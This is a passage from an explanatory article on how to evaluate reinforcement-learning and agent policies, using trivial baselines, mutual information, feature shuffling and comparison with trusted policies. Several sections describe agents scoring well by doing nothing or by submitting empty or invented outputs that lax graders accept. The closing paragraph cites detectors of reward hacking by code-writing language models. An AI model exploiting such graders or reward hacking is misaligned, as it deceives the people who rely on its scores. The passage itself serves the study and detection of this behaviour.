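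Those 13 agents may still be useful. An agent that scored 36% passed 18 tasks, and all 18 could be among the 31 that require action. Another agent with the same score might have passed most of its tasks by not acting. The total score is the same for both, so it would help to report results separately for tasks that require action and tasks that don't.

The do-nothing score also changes which agents look like good value. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) plots accuracy against cost and identifies the agents that give the best accuracy for a given budget. Each curve starts at zero accuracy and zero cost, because not deploying an agent is always an option. But on the original airline tasks, the curve would start at 38% accuracy if it included an agent that does nothing.

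| Agent | Score on the airline tasks | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | close to $0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash High | 28% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | $5.43 |
| o4-mini High | 56% | $11.36 |

The leaderboard marks the three models in this table as the best value. Doing nothing scores higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash High and costs less. DeepSeek V3 is also poor value by this measure, because for the same cost an operator could send a random 48% of the tasks to o4-mini High, ignore the rest, and expect a score of almost 47%. No airline would want a service that ignores 52% of its tasks, so this score is a poor basis for choosing a model.

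### What the later versions changed

Researchers have since corrected or removed many of the original tasks. The Princeton project lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, answer keys that broke the airline's rules, unclear instructions, and past dates that made the request impossible. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* excludes these tasks and reports scores between 32% and 83% for 13 agents on the remaining 26.

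A do-nothing agent can pass a task that has none of those faults, with a correct answer key and clear instructions, if the agent should refuse the customer's request. Depending on which tasks the project removed, the clean set could contain anywhere from none to all 19 of the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes, so the do-nothing score on that set could be anywhere from 0% to 73%. The agents' scores on the clean set therefore can't be compared with the do-nothing score of 38% on the original set.

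*SABER* (2025) evaluates agents on another corrected version, tau-Bench Verified. Sierra, the company behind tau-bench, used SABER's analysis for more than 75 task fixes listed in the documentation of *tau2 bench*. The fixes include removing incorrect expected actions and repairing impossible constraints. They make the test fairer, but they could raise or lower the do-nothing score. For example, removing an expected action that the rules forbid may leave a task that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Sierra's *tau3-bench* is larger still, with 375 tasks in four domains, so the original percentages don't carry over to it. Running a do-nothing policy on each version would measure its current score with almost no compute.

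Other tests can also give credit for empty submissions. Zhu and colleagues found that in WebArena, which tests agents on websites, the grader accepts an empty reply when a task has no valid answer. Zhang and colleagues examined their own test, in which an agent must download trade records, clean them and submit the result. The original grader checked a submission's form but never compared the records with the correct ones. An empty data file with tidy supporting information scored 0.648 out of 1, and a file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file.

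In that test, a simple script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while two leading models scored 97.5. The script wasn't a do-nothing agent, since the software around each model handled most of the task by retrying failed downloads and removing duplicates. But the test could barely distinguish runs with a model from runs without one. When Zhang and colleagues gave those jobs to the models and graded the records themselves, average scores ranged from 0 to 0.974. In a smaller experiment, changing only the grader still left every model tied, because the surrounding software submitted the same records whichever model was running.

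### Setting the zero point

One remedy is to set the score so that doing nothing earns zero, as in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, where agents try to keep a simulated electricity grid from blacking out. A grid can often run for some time without intervention, and an agent would otherwise get credit for that time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test lasts 1,000 steps and the grid survives for 400 of them if nobody touches it. An agent that keeps the grid running for 550 steps has survived 55% of the test, but it has added only 150 of the 600 steps it could have gained, so its calibrated score is 25%. An agent whose switching causes a blackout at step 300 has survived 30% of the test, but its calibrated score is −17% because the grid would have lasted 100 steps longer without it, a harm that the raw score doesn't show.

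The general formula is

calibrated score = (V − V₀) / (V₁ − V₀),

where V is the value of the agent's policy, V₀ is the value of the trivial policy, and V₁ is the value of a perfect policy or some other agreed standard. For the machine, "always run" earns 45% of the maximum on the raw scale and 0 on the calibrated one. Following the sensor that misses 20% of worn days earns 89% on the raw scale and 80% on the calibrated one.

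Calibration can't repair a biased estimate, however. If never treating scores 90% and the clinicians score 72%, resetting zero to 90% would give the clinicians a negative score for treating sicker patients. When an obviously bad policy scores higher than experienced doctors, the evaluation is probably wrong, and researchers should investigate it before using it to rank other policies.

An agent also needs to be compared with the best constant action, which is not always doing nothing. If a machine breakdown really does cost 1,000, an agent that trusts the imperfect sensor looks excellent next to "always run", but servicing every day beats both.

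The best constant action is usually easy to find. With 25 possible treatments, researchers need to evaluate 25 constant policies. For an order quantity or a bid, they can try a range of fixed values. In a customer-service test, they might try an empty reply and a standard refusal. Zhu and colleagues' results are a reason to also test an agent that recites the whole database. Such an agent could pass a further 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks because the grader only searched the reply for the right words.

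The best of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so researchers should choose the constant action on one set of data and measure it on another. When they work from old records, they should also report the effective sample size for that action, since a constant treatment may match very few patients. Few developers of agent tests compare their results with even a trivial agent's. At least seven of the ten tests that Zhu and colleagues assessed, including tau-bench, came without results for one. Anyone who publishes a learned policy's score should also publish the best constant action's score, measured on the same cases and by the same method.

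## How can one measure whether a policy responds to the state?

A policy's score doesn't show whether it uses its state features. To find out, an evaluator has to examine the actions themselves, which takes four steps:

1. Stop training, then collect states from the policy's own runs and from other sources.
2. Tabulate the policy's actions, overall and by group of states.
3. Summarize the tables with entropy and mutual information.
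4. Change the inputs and record what happens to the actions and the return.

Tables and summary measures can show that actions and states go together. Only changing the inputs shows that a particular feature affects the action.

### Collecting states and tabulating actions

Over 1,000 mornings, a policy that follows the machine's sensor runs the machine about 900 times and services it about 100 times. A policy that ignores the sensor and services the machine on a random tenth of mornings produces the same totals. Counting actions separately for each sensor reading distinguishes the two policies. The sensor-following policy services the machine on all 100 mornings when the sensor reads worn and on none when it reads healthy, while the random policy services it on about 10 worn mornings and 90 healthy ones.

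The groups have to reflect something that should change the decision. If states are grouped by weekday, the sensor-following policy services the machine about 10% of the time in every group, so it looks state-independent. In Flatland, a useful table would separate trains waiting to depart from trains already moving, because the "forward" command affects the two differently.

The sepsis policy that seemed to rely on the previous fluid dose takes different actions in different states. Gross tabulated its actions across 717 states and found that it gives no treatment in 32.4%, the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors in 20.4%, the next-highest dose of fluids without vasopressors in 14.9%, and the maximum dose of both in 2.8%. These percentages weight every state equally, however many patients reach it, so Gross also calculated what happens to patients. More than half receive maximum fluids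 at some point, and about a fifth survive without ever receiving either treatment.

States from a policy's own runs show how it behaves in practice, but they can leave out the cases that would reveal which features it responds to. For example, if the machine wears out every ten days, a policy that reads only the day number services it exactly when the sensor reads "worn", so a table of actions by sensor reading looks perfect. The evaluator needs mornings when the day number and the sensor disagree, such as those after the crew missed a service. These can come from runs with some random actions, another policy's runs, historical records, or a simulator started in unusual conditions. A separate table for each source is best, because the mix of states affects every summary measure.

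### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how unpredictable the action is. If p(a) is the share of decisions on which the policy takes action a, the overall action entropy in bits is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

The conditional entropy H(A|S) is the unpredictability that remains once the state is known. To calculate it, find the entropy within each state and average the results, weighting each state by how often it occurs. The mutual information I(S;A) is the difference between the two, so

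H(A) = I(S;A) + H(A|S).

| Policy | H(A) | I(S;A) | H(A\|S) | Average return per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Flip a coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on a random 90% of mornings | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 3.4 |
| Follow the sensor | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Invert the sensor | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 | −6.8 |

Neither the overall entropy of the actions nor their entropy given the state is enough on its own to identify the state-independent policies. The coin-flipping policy has the highest overall entropy in the table, but its actions have no mutual information with the state. Running the machine on a random 90% of mornings gives the same overall entropy as following the sensor. During training, engineers usually monitor the policy entropy H(A|S), which is zero both for a policy that always runs the machine and for one that follows the sensor perfectly.

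Mutual information separates these cases, but it doesn't measure whether the response is good, since doing the opposite of what the sensor indicates scores as high as following it. Its size also depends on how often each state occurs. If the machine were worn on only 1% of mornings, a perfect policy would score only 0.081 bits. An evaluator should therefore compare the score with a trusted policy's score on the same states, or use a balanced set of states. With equal numbers of healthy and worn mornings, following the sensor scores 1 bit, and any policy that ignores the state still scores zero.

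For a deterministic policy, H(A|S) is zero, so the mutual information equals the overall action entropy. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, used this shortcut for simulated robots. They sorted the continuous actions into bins, counted how often the actions fell in each bin over 50 episodes, and calculated the entropy of the counts.

The shortcut treats every change of action as a response to the state as a whole. Gross's sepsis policy is also deterministic. If every state counts equally, the percentages above imply a mutual information between about 2.4 and 3.4 bits, out of a possible 4.64 for 25 actions. But the feature tests suggest that the policy mainly continues or adjusts the last dose. A policy can therefore have high mutual information with the full state and still respond weakly to the patient's condition.

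### Estimating mutual information from a sample

Small samples make mutual information look too high. Suppose a policy chooses among five actions at random, and an evaluator records ten decisions in each of 100 states. Some actions will come up more often in some states by chance, and the calculation will give about 0.3 bits instead of zero. For m states, k actions and N decisions, the excess is roughly (m − 1)(k − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. With 100,000 decisions, the excess falls to about 0.003 bits. If the policy's action probabilities are available, an evaluator can avoid most of the problem by using them instead of counting sampled actions.

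Psychologists can't read the probabilities behind a person's choices, so they have to work from counts. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, a study of human decisions, *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*

 adds 0.01 to the count of every action in each state before calculating the mutual information. So small an addition removes little of the excess for a policy that really does act at random.

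A shuffling test can show whether the estimated mutual information between states and actions is larger than chance would produce. The evaluator shuffles the recorded actions among the states, recalculates the mutual information, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the original value exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) found in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this test fails badly on data recorded during training. They applied it to transfer entropy, which measures how much one agent's past actions help predict another's next action. They paired agents from separate runs that had never interacted, so every positive result was false. At a significance threshold of about 5%, the test flagged 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another. All the agents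 had explored less as training went on, and this shared trend looked like influence.

The same thing can happen between states and actions. Suppose that in the first 100 mornings the machine is worn half the time and the agent services it on a random half of the mornings. In the last 100, the machine is worn 10% of the time and the agent always runs it. The agent ignores the machine's condition throughout, but in the pooled data the machine is worn on 50% of the mornings when the agent services it and only 23% of the mornings when the agent runs it.

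Papadopoulos and Psannis reduced the false positives to 3.05% and 11.8% by using only the last third of each run, after exploration had levelled off. Shuffling within short blocks of training time gave 5.25% and 5.50%. Neither method fully worked in a version with four learning agents. Freezing the policy before collecting data removes the drift in the policy itself. Papadopoulos and Psannis also measured the mutual information between observations and actions. They concluded that a value from one training run describes that run and not the algorithm, so an evaluator should repeat the measurement over several runs.

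### Reasoning that varies but ignores the problem

A table of actions is impractical when the output is a long text. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate for language-model agents that write out their reasoning before each action. The researchers trained small models, mostly with 3 billion parameters, on tasks that included box-pushing puzzles, navigation on slippery ice, mathematics and online shopping. During training, the models often developed what the researchers call template collapse, in which the reasoning stays varied across attempts at the same problem but becomes much the same across different problems. If X is the prompt and Z the reasoning, H(Z|X) stays high while I(X;Z) falls, so the reasoning resembles the coin-flipping policy.

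The estimate works by retrieval. For each piece of reasoning, the software calculates the probability that the model would produce it given each prompt in the batch. The retrieval is correct if the probability is highest for the prompt that produced the reasoning. When reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, accuracy falls to chance, which is 1.56% for a batch of 64 prompts. A second version takes the log-probability of the reasoning under the right prompt and subtracts its log-probability under an average of all the prompts.

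Without a remedy, retrieval accuracy fell first and task success fell later, while the conditional entropy H(Z|X) stayed high. Monitoring entropy alone would therefore have missed the early warning. Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information measure had a modest but useful rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

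Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to prompts on which every attempt earns a similar reward. The model learns almost nothing from these prompts about which reasoning worked. Training also includes terms that keep the model close to its original behaviour and keep its output varied. These terms have the same strength on every prompt regardless of reward, so they dominate the update when the rewards are similar.

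Their remedy is to update the model only on prompts where rewards differ. For each batch, the software ranks prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total. The table shows the peak success rates of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO.

| Task | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (box-pushing) | 12.9% | 28.9% |
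| FrozenLake (slippery grid) | 67.0% | 77.9% |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics) | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Countdown (arithmetic) | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Filtering raised the average success rate in all 11 combinations of algorithm, model and input type. Of the 40 individual results, 30 improved, 2 stayed the same and 8 got worse, mostly by about a percentage point or less. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because what appears to be the same Sokoban comparison shows gains of 8, 16 and 20 points in different parts of the paper. Filtering helped least when all prompts had similar reward variance. Its advantage on FrozenLake disappeared when 80% or more of the movement was random, because the variance then reflected luck.

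The explanation has some experimental support. Wang and colleagues split prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the mutual-information estimate fell at every step. But higher mutual information did not reliably mean higher success. In another set of Sokoban runs, selecting prompts by reasoning length gave the highest retrieval accuracy, 91%, but a success rate of only 16%. One of the variance filters gave the lowest accuracy, 36%, and the highest success rate, 45%.

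RAGEN-2 measures reasoning text but not actions. A model could write the same boilerplate for every puzzle and still choose the right moves, or describe each puzzle accurately and then make the same move every time. A model that merely copied the prompt into its reasoning would probably score very well on retrieval. An evaluator would also need to calculate mutual information for the chosen actions to detect a degenerate policy.

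### Shuffling a feature across states

The evaluator randomly shuffles one feature's values across the collected states, leaves the other features unchanged, and records how often the policy's action changes. To measure the effect on return, the evaluator runs the policy in a simulator and replaces the feature's value at each step with one drawn from the collected states.

For the policy that follows the machine's sensor, shuffling the reading changes the action on 18% of mornings and lowers the average return from 8.8 to 3.4. For "always run", neither the action nor the return changes. For the policy that inverts the sensor, the action also changes on 18% of mornings, but the return rises from −6.8 to −1.4. Both the action and the return are therefore worth recording, because a policy can use a feature in a way that lowers its return. If the policy is random, the evaluator should compare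 action probabilities, since two coin flips differ half the time even when the input stays the same.

Shuffling also detects the policy that decides when to service the machine based on the day number. In the policy's own runs, its actions have 0.469 bits of mutual information with the sensor reading, but they don't change when the evaluator shuffles that reading.

Shuffling one feature at a time can understate the importance of features that carry the same information. Suppose the machine has two identical sensors, and the policy services the machine if either sensor reads "worn". Shuffling one sensor causes some unnecessary services but no breakdowns, and the return falls only from 8.8 to about 7.7. Shuffling both together lowers the return to 3.4. An evaluator should also shuffle related features as a group.

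Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among contributors, offer a more complete answer. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) measures the return when the policy has only some of its features and acts as the original policy would on average, given those features. Each feature's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. For two identical sensors, the return is 8.8 with either one and 3.4 with neither, so each sensor's share is half the difference, or 2.7. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes it an axiom that the shares add up to the full difference. The drawback is that the number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. The sepsis policy's 47 features have about 140 trillion combinations, so an evaluator could test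 only a sample.

A test that needs less computation is to nudge a feature slightly and check whether the action changes. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a nudge may be too small to change the action even when the policy uses the feature. For example, if a policy services the machine above 80 degrees, raising a reading from 60 to 61 does not change the action. Shuffling covers the feature's whole observed range, but it can create combinations of values that never occur in practice, and the policy's response to those may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves.

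### Replaying actions without observations

Open-loop replay removes all the observations at once. The evaluator records the actions from one run and repeats them in the same order in a new run, whatever happens. If the return drops, the original actions depended on events that the new run didn't repeat. Replaying the sensor-following policy's actions on new mornings earns an average of 3.4 a day instead of 8.8. In a simulator, the new run must have different random events, because replaying actions against identical events reproduces the original score for any policy.

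A successful replay is harder to interpret because it shows that the observations weren't needed under those conditions, but doesn't show whether the policy used them. If the machine always wears out on schedule, replaying the recorded actions works as well as running the original policy, even if that policy used a sensor reading every morning.

Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery directly in the physical world*, demonstrated the difference with a cylinder in a small water channel. An agent set the cylinder's rotation 30 times a second to either raise or lower the drag on it. Every agent received the drag measurement, its previous command and the motor's speed. Some also received a detailed map of the water flow behind the cylinder. The researchers ran training ten times in each condition, with 60 one-minute episodes per run.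 They later replayed recorded actions from three training runs per goal, five times per recording, letting the water settle before each trial.

| Goal | Trained with the flow map | Replay without observations | Trained without the flow map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise drag | +25.5% | +23.2% | +1.8% |
| Lower drag | −32.4% | −32.1% | −31.4% |

Replaying the agent's sequence of actions kept most of the benefit for both goals. A simple back-and-forth rotation at a fixed rhythm did about as well, raising drag by 26.6% or lowering it by 29.7%. But none of the ten agents trained without the flow map learned to raise drag effectively. Three other learning algorithms also failed without the map, one of them after ten hours of training. The map helped the agent find a good sequence of actions, but wasn't needed to repeat it. A designer who removed the map because replay had succeeded, and then retrained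 the agent, would probably not have recovered the policy.

Terpin and D'Andrea suggest that the agents struggled because rotating the cylinder usually lowers drag at first. Drag initially fell in 94.4% of the recorded episodes, and in 96.1% of those that ended with a sustained increase in drag. An agent trying to raise drag therefore tends to lose reward before it gains any, while an agent trying to lower drag tends to gain reward immediately. This pattern is consistent with the results but doesn't prove that the initial fall in drag caused the agents' difficulty.

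The replays also took place under closely matched conditions, and the agent that could still observe the flow did slightly better at raising drag. Terpin and D'Andrea did not test replay under disturbances. They propose changing the starting flow, the timing of the actions or the speed of the incoming water, which would show whether the policy needs its observations when conditions are less predictable.

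## What do inspections of individual decisions reveal?

Mutual information and feature shuffling summarize a whole policy in one or two numbers. A policy can respond to its features in most states and still choose badly in the few where the decision matters most. An evaluator has to examine individual decisions to find those states.

Researchers often begin with an explanation of the policy, such as a picture of the inputs that influenced a choice. Such explanations can be wrong, and people tend not to notice.

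### How explanations mislead

A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Software usually makes one by blurring or otherwise altering a small patch of the image and measuring how much the output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

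Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game. In Amidar, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps of a trained agent often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, so perhaps the agent was using the score to keep its place on a memorized route. The researchers reset the displayed score, randomized it, froze it or made it count down. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the highlighting hardly changed, and the correlation between the two changes was only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score affected this agent, but they didn't show which changes to the score would lower its reward.

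Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's saliency had no consistent relationship with its distance from the player, and moving the enemies had almost no effect, although closer enemies had also seemed to observers to light up more strongly.

More recently, Towers, Du and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different goals (*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, 2025). The goals were to eat dots, hunt ghosts, survive and lose a life. They gave 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People who saw a video of the agent in a similar situation were right 53.0% of the time, but those who saw a saliency map were right only 22.5% of the time. People who saw saliency maps most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots.

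The participants were members of the public, and engineers might do better. But how well participants felt they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy, so an engineer's feeling of understanding is probably weak evidence too. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most saliency studies still interpret a few pictures from a single agent by eye.

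*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a form of ablation as the standard way to check an explanation. If the explanation is correct, removing the features or states identified as critical should lower performance substantially, and removing the others should make little difference. A method that only describes recorded behaviour needs a check like this before anyone relies on it. The five methods below differ in how much of this check they already include.

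| Method | What the evaluator changes | What the evaluator measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking decisions | The action, in selected states | Reward |
| Mining rules | Nothing, unless the evaluator also enforces the rules | Patterns in recorded actions |
| Policy maps | Two of the inputs | The action |
| Personalization test | The effect of a feature on reward, in a simulation | How often a pattern appears by chance |
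| Comparison with a trusted policy | Nothing | The difference between two policies' actions |

### Ranking decisions by their effect on reward

Suppose an evaluator takes the policy that follows the machine's sensor and replaces its action with "run" in one state at a time. This changes nothing on healthy mornings, but on worn mornings it lowers the average return from 8.8 to 4. Everything this policy gains over "always run" therefore comes from its decisions on worn mornings.

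Most tasks have too many states to test one by one. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, use random samples instead:

1. Choose a default action, such as repeating the previous action.
2. Group similar states, for example by rounding their features.
3. Run the policy many times, using the default action in a different random selection of groups each time.
4. Mark each run as a pass if its reward exceeds a threshold, and otherwise as a fail.
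5. Rank the groups by how strongly passing goes with keeping the policy's own action.

The ranking formulas come from software testing, where programmers use them to find the line of code causing a bug. To check the ranking, Pouget and colleagues kept the policy's actions in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, keeping the policy's actions in 31% of states recovered 90% of the original reward. With a random ranking, it took 65% of states.

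The simplified policy recovered 90% of the reward in 17 of 23 Atari games, but in 13 of those 17 it still followed the original policy on at least 84% of steps. In Space Invaders, following the original in 30% of states was enough, but the agent visits some states far more often than others, and those 30% accounted for 93% of its steps. So most decisions in these games may well matter. In the other six of the 23 games, the simplified policy never recovered 90% of the reward, because the test runs had missed too many states.

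The ranking also depends on the default action. If the default is "service", replacing an "always run" policy's actions with it on healthy mornings lowers the return from 4 to −6.8. The policy then appears to make an important decision on healthy mornings, although it does the same thing every day. An evaluator should therefore try every constant action as the default. If using one of them in every state does not lower the return, the policy is no better than that constant action.

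A decision's high importance rank doesn't mean that the policy chose well. When Pouget and colleagues compared a good CartPole policy with a bad one, the two agreed on 80% of actions in the top tenth of states and differed mostly in lower-ranked states. Someone who inspected only the most important decisions could miss what was wrong with the bad policy.

### Mining rules from recorded runs

Rule mining summarizes many decisions as short if-then rules. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) record 600 episodes of a trained agent's states and actions. A program called LIME varies the inputs around some of these states to estimate which features affect the agent's choice. A rule-learning algorithm then searches the records for conditions under which the agent takes or avoids each action, favouring features that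 LIME rated as important. The researchers keep rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply at least 1% of the time. One simple rule from a Pac-Man agent is "don't go north if there is a wall to the north".

In this version of Pac-Man, eating a capsule scares the ghosts for a while. Colliding with a scared ghost earns 200 points, while colliding with any other ghost loses 500 and ends the game. Tappler and colleagues noticed that their PPO agents chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into dangerous ones. The mined rules suggest why, and the table gives the proportion of them that include whether a ghost is scared and the proportion that include any ghost feature.

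| What the rule includes | Agent | Small level | Medium level | Original level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a ghost is scared | DQN | 60% | 45% | 13% |
| Whether a ghost is scared | PPO | 21% | 24% | 5% |
| Any feature of a ghost | DQN | 82% | 72% | 62% |
| Any feature of a ghost | PPO | 78% | 67% | 50% |

The PPO rules included ghosts almost as often as the DQN rules did, but they included whether the ghosts were dangerous much less often. An overall measure of responsiveness could easily miss this difference, because the PPO agents clearly responded to ghosts.

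This fits the reckless play, but it doesn't prove that the PPO agents ignored the danger. A rule can leave out a feature because another one stands in for it, or include a feature that the policy never uses. For example, "service when the sensor reads worn" would perfectly match the decisions of the earlier policy that uses only the day number. LIME offers some protection because it varies the inputs, but the rules come from recorded behaviour. A more direct test would switch a ghost between scared and dangerous and record whether the agent changed direction.

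The comparison isn't evidence about PPO in general, because the two kinds of agent used different discount factors and the PPO agents trained without an entropy bonus. The lack of a bonus may have made them commit early to chasing ghosts.

Tappler and colleagues also extend each rule to similar situations, for example by rotating "don't go north into a wall" to cover the other three directions, and then force the agent to obey the resulting set of rules. If the reward rises, the agent has learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in the others. In the Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of these rule sets raised the reward significantly, compared with at most 2% of random changes to the agent's actions. On the original level, enforcing a combination of useful rules raised the average reward of the DQN agents from 1,590 to 2,014, while training them for twice as long gave 1,552.

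Tappler and colleagues could not check their explanation of the reckless play by enforcing rules, because this method does not work well for PPO agents.

### Mapping a policy against known theory

A policy map plots the chosen action against two state features while everything else stays fixed. A policy that orders the same quantity every day produces a flat map. Maps are most useful when the shape of the best policy is known from theory.

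In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) trained agents to order stock for thousands of simulated products. When orders arrive immediately, the best policy is to order enough to bring stock up to a fixed level, so each extra unit in stock should reduce the order by one. The researchers varied the stock level for three products and plotted the agent's orders against it. The lines were almost exactly straight, with a slope of −1. The agent's average reward was also within 0.5% of the optimum.

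They then made each order take two periods to arrive. The agent had to consider both the stock on hand and the stock due next period. According to theory, its order should never rise when either one rises, but the map for one product showed places where it did. Yet the policy earned 0.29% more on average than one standard ordering rule and 0.79% more than another, even though both rules used the true demand distribution, which the agent did not receive.

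To understand this result, Maggiar and colleagues marked on the map the states that the agent had visited in testing. These states clustered in one region, and the agent gained little from learning good decisions elsewhere. This explains why the violations cost so little, and partly explains why they occurred. The violations could become expensive if a supply disruption or a jump in demand pushed the stock outside that region. An evaluator should therefore mark the visited states on any policy map and treat faults among them as more urgent.

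A poor policy can also produce a map with the right shape. In the simpler task, an agent trained on only three products already appeared to order up to a fixed level, but it had not learned good levels.

Maps become harder to use as the number of features grows. With a five-period delay, Maggiar and colleagues varied two stock quantities and set the other three to zero, which would rarely happen in real operations. The maps contained more odd behaviour. Many tasks also have no theory to compare the maps with. An evaluator can still look for sudden jumps or flat areas, but has to judge whether they are mistakes.

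### Could the differences have arisen by chance?

If an agent that keeps learning while in use seems to treat two situations differently, the difference may come from luck. Suppose a phone app sends exercise suggestions, and the user happens to be inactive after the first few weekend ones. The app lowers its estimate of how well weekend suggestions work and sends fewer of them, so it collects less evidence that could correct the mistake. It may treat weekends and weekdays differently for months, even if suggestions work equally well on both.

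*Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) develops a test for this problem and applies it to HeartSteps, a trial of a mobile app for people with high blood pressure. Each of the 91 users had a separate learning algorithm that decided at random, five times a day, whether to send an activity suggestion. The algorithm adjusted the probability of sending one according to its forecast of how much a suggestion would increase the user's steps over the next 30 minutes.

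One of the algorithm's features, called variation, records whether the user's step count at that time of day has recently been more variable than usual. The null hypothesis is that variation makes no difference to the benefit of a suggestion. The test has four steps:

1. Fit a model of each user's steps to the trial data.
2. Remove the part of the model that lets variation change the benefit of a suggestion.
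3. Rerun the learning algorithm 500 times for each user in this altered world, keeping nearly all of the recorded circumstances the same.
4. Compare the real trial with the 500 simulated ones.

Ghosh and colleagues counted a user as showing a pattern if the forecast favoured the same value of the feature at least 90% of the time. They left out users with too little usable data, so the totals below differ. They also tested whether suggestions appeared almost always helpful or almost always unhelpful, against the null hypothesis that suggestions never make a difference.

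| Pattern in the forecasts | Users in the trial | Simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on variation | 39 of 60 | Always fewer |
| Depends on location | 7 of 12 | Always fewer |
| Depends on recent use of the app | 4 of 43 | Typically more |
| Almost always favours one action | 18 of 63 | More extreme in about 20% |

The algorithm's randomness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the patterns for variation and location, but it can easily explain the pattern for recent app use, which the designers had expected to be useful.

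Of the 18 users in the last row, 17 had forecasts that almost always favoured sending a suggestion, and none of the 500 simulated trials produced that many. The simulations more often produced users whose forecasts were almost always against it, so counting both directions together hid the result. Ghosh and colleagues looked at the directions separately only as a refinement, which calls for some caution, but the result is still strong evidence. For these users, the algorithm may have correctly learned that a suggestion is worth sending in almost any circumstances.

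Simple shuffling can make a trend during learning look like a response to the state. Rerunning the algorithm avoids this problem but requires a realistic simulation. Ghosh and colleagues assumed that users' steps followed a linear model that did not change during the trial. They also kept features such as app use as recorded, although the suggestions may have affected those features. The test examines the algorithm's forecasts, so it doesn't measure how much more people walked because of the personalization. It is also unnecessary for a policy that has stopped learning, since an evaluator can read its action probabilities in each state.

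### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

The last method requires only an existing policy that people consider acceptable, not a theory of the best policy. Pan and colleagues built a test called Polynomaly from their traffic and pandemic experiments. A detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and classifies the unknown one as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases.

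Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, calculate how far its action probabilities are from those of the trusted policy in the same state. The score is either the average of these distances or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random scores would give 50%.

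| Task and fault in the reward | Problematic policies | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge, wrong weight | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Motorway merge, only part of the road measured | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Motorway merge, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weight | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 88.1% |

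(The averages use Jensen–Shannon divergence and the ranges use Hellinger distance, two standard measures of the difference between probability distributions.)

No detector worked well on every task. The average distance was barely better than guessing for the reward that led cars to stop on the ramp. The range did better there, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which score to use. The samples are also small. The first row compares 7 problematic policies with 3 acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so reordering one pair changes the result by almost 5 percentage points.

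A more basic problem is that the average distance from a trusted policy can't show whether a policy is better or worse. In the machine example, suppose the trusted policy is "always run", which earns an acceptable 4 a day. A policy that follows the sensor differs from it on 10% of mornings and earns 8.8. A policy that services the machine on a random 10% of mornings has the same average distance but earns 3.4. A large distance is still a good reason to inspect a policy.

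Later work has extended anomaly detection. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) applies it to groups of attempts by language models that write code, and varies the share of honest attempts in each group. The share matters because an honest attempt is the outlier if most of the group cheats. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) includes a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the reward, such as sudden jumps. Its threshold is the 90th percentile of scores from training data, so it would flag about a tenth of that data, but it might never flag a policy that steadily repeats one action.

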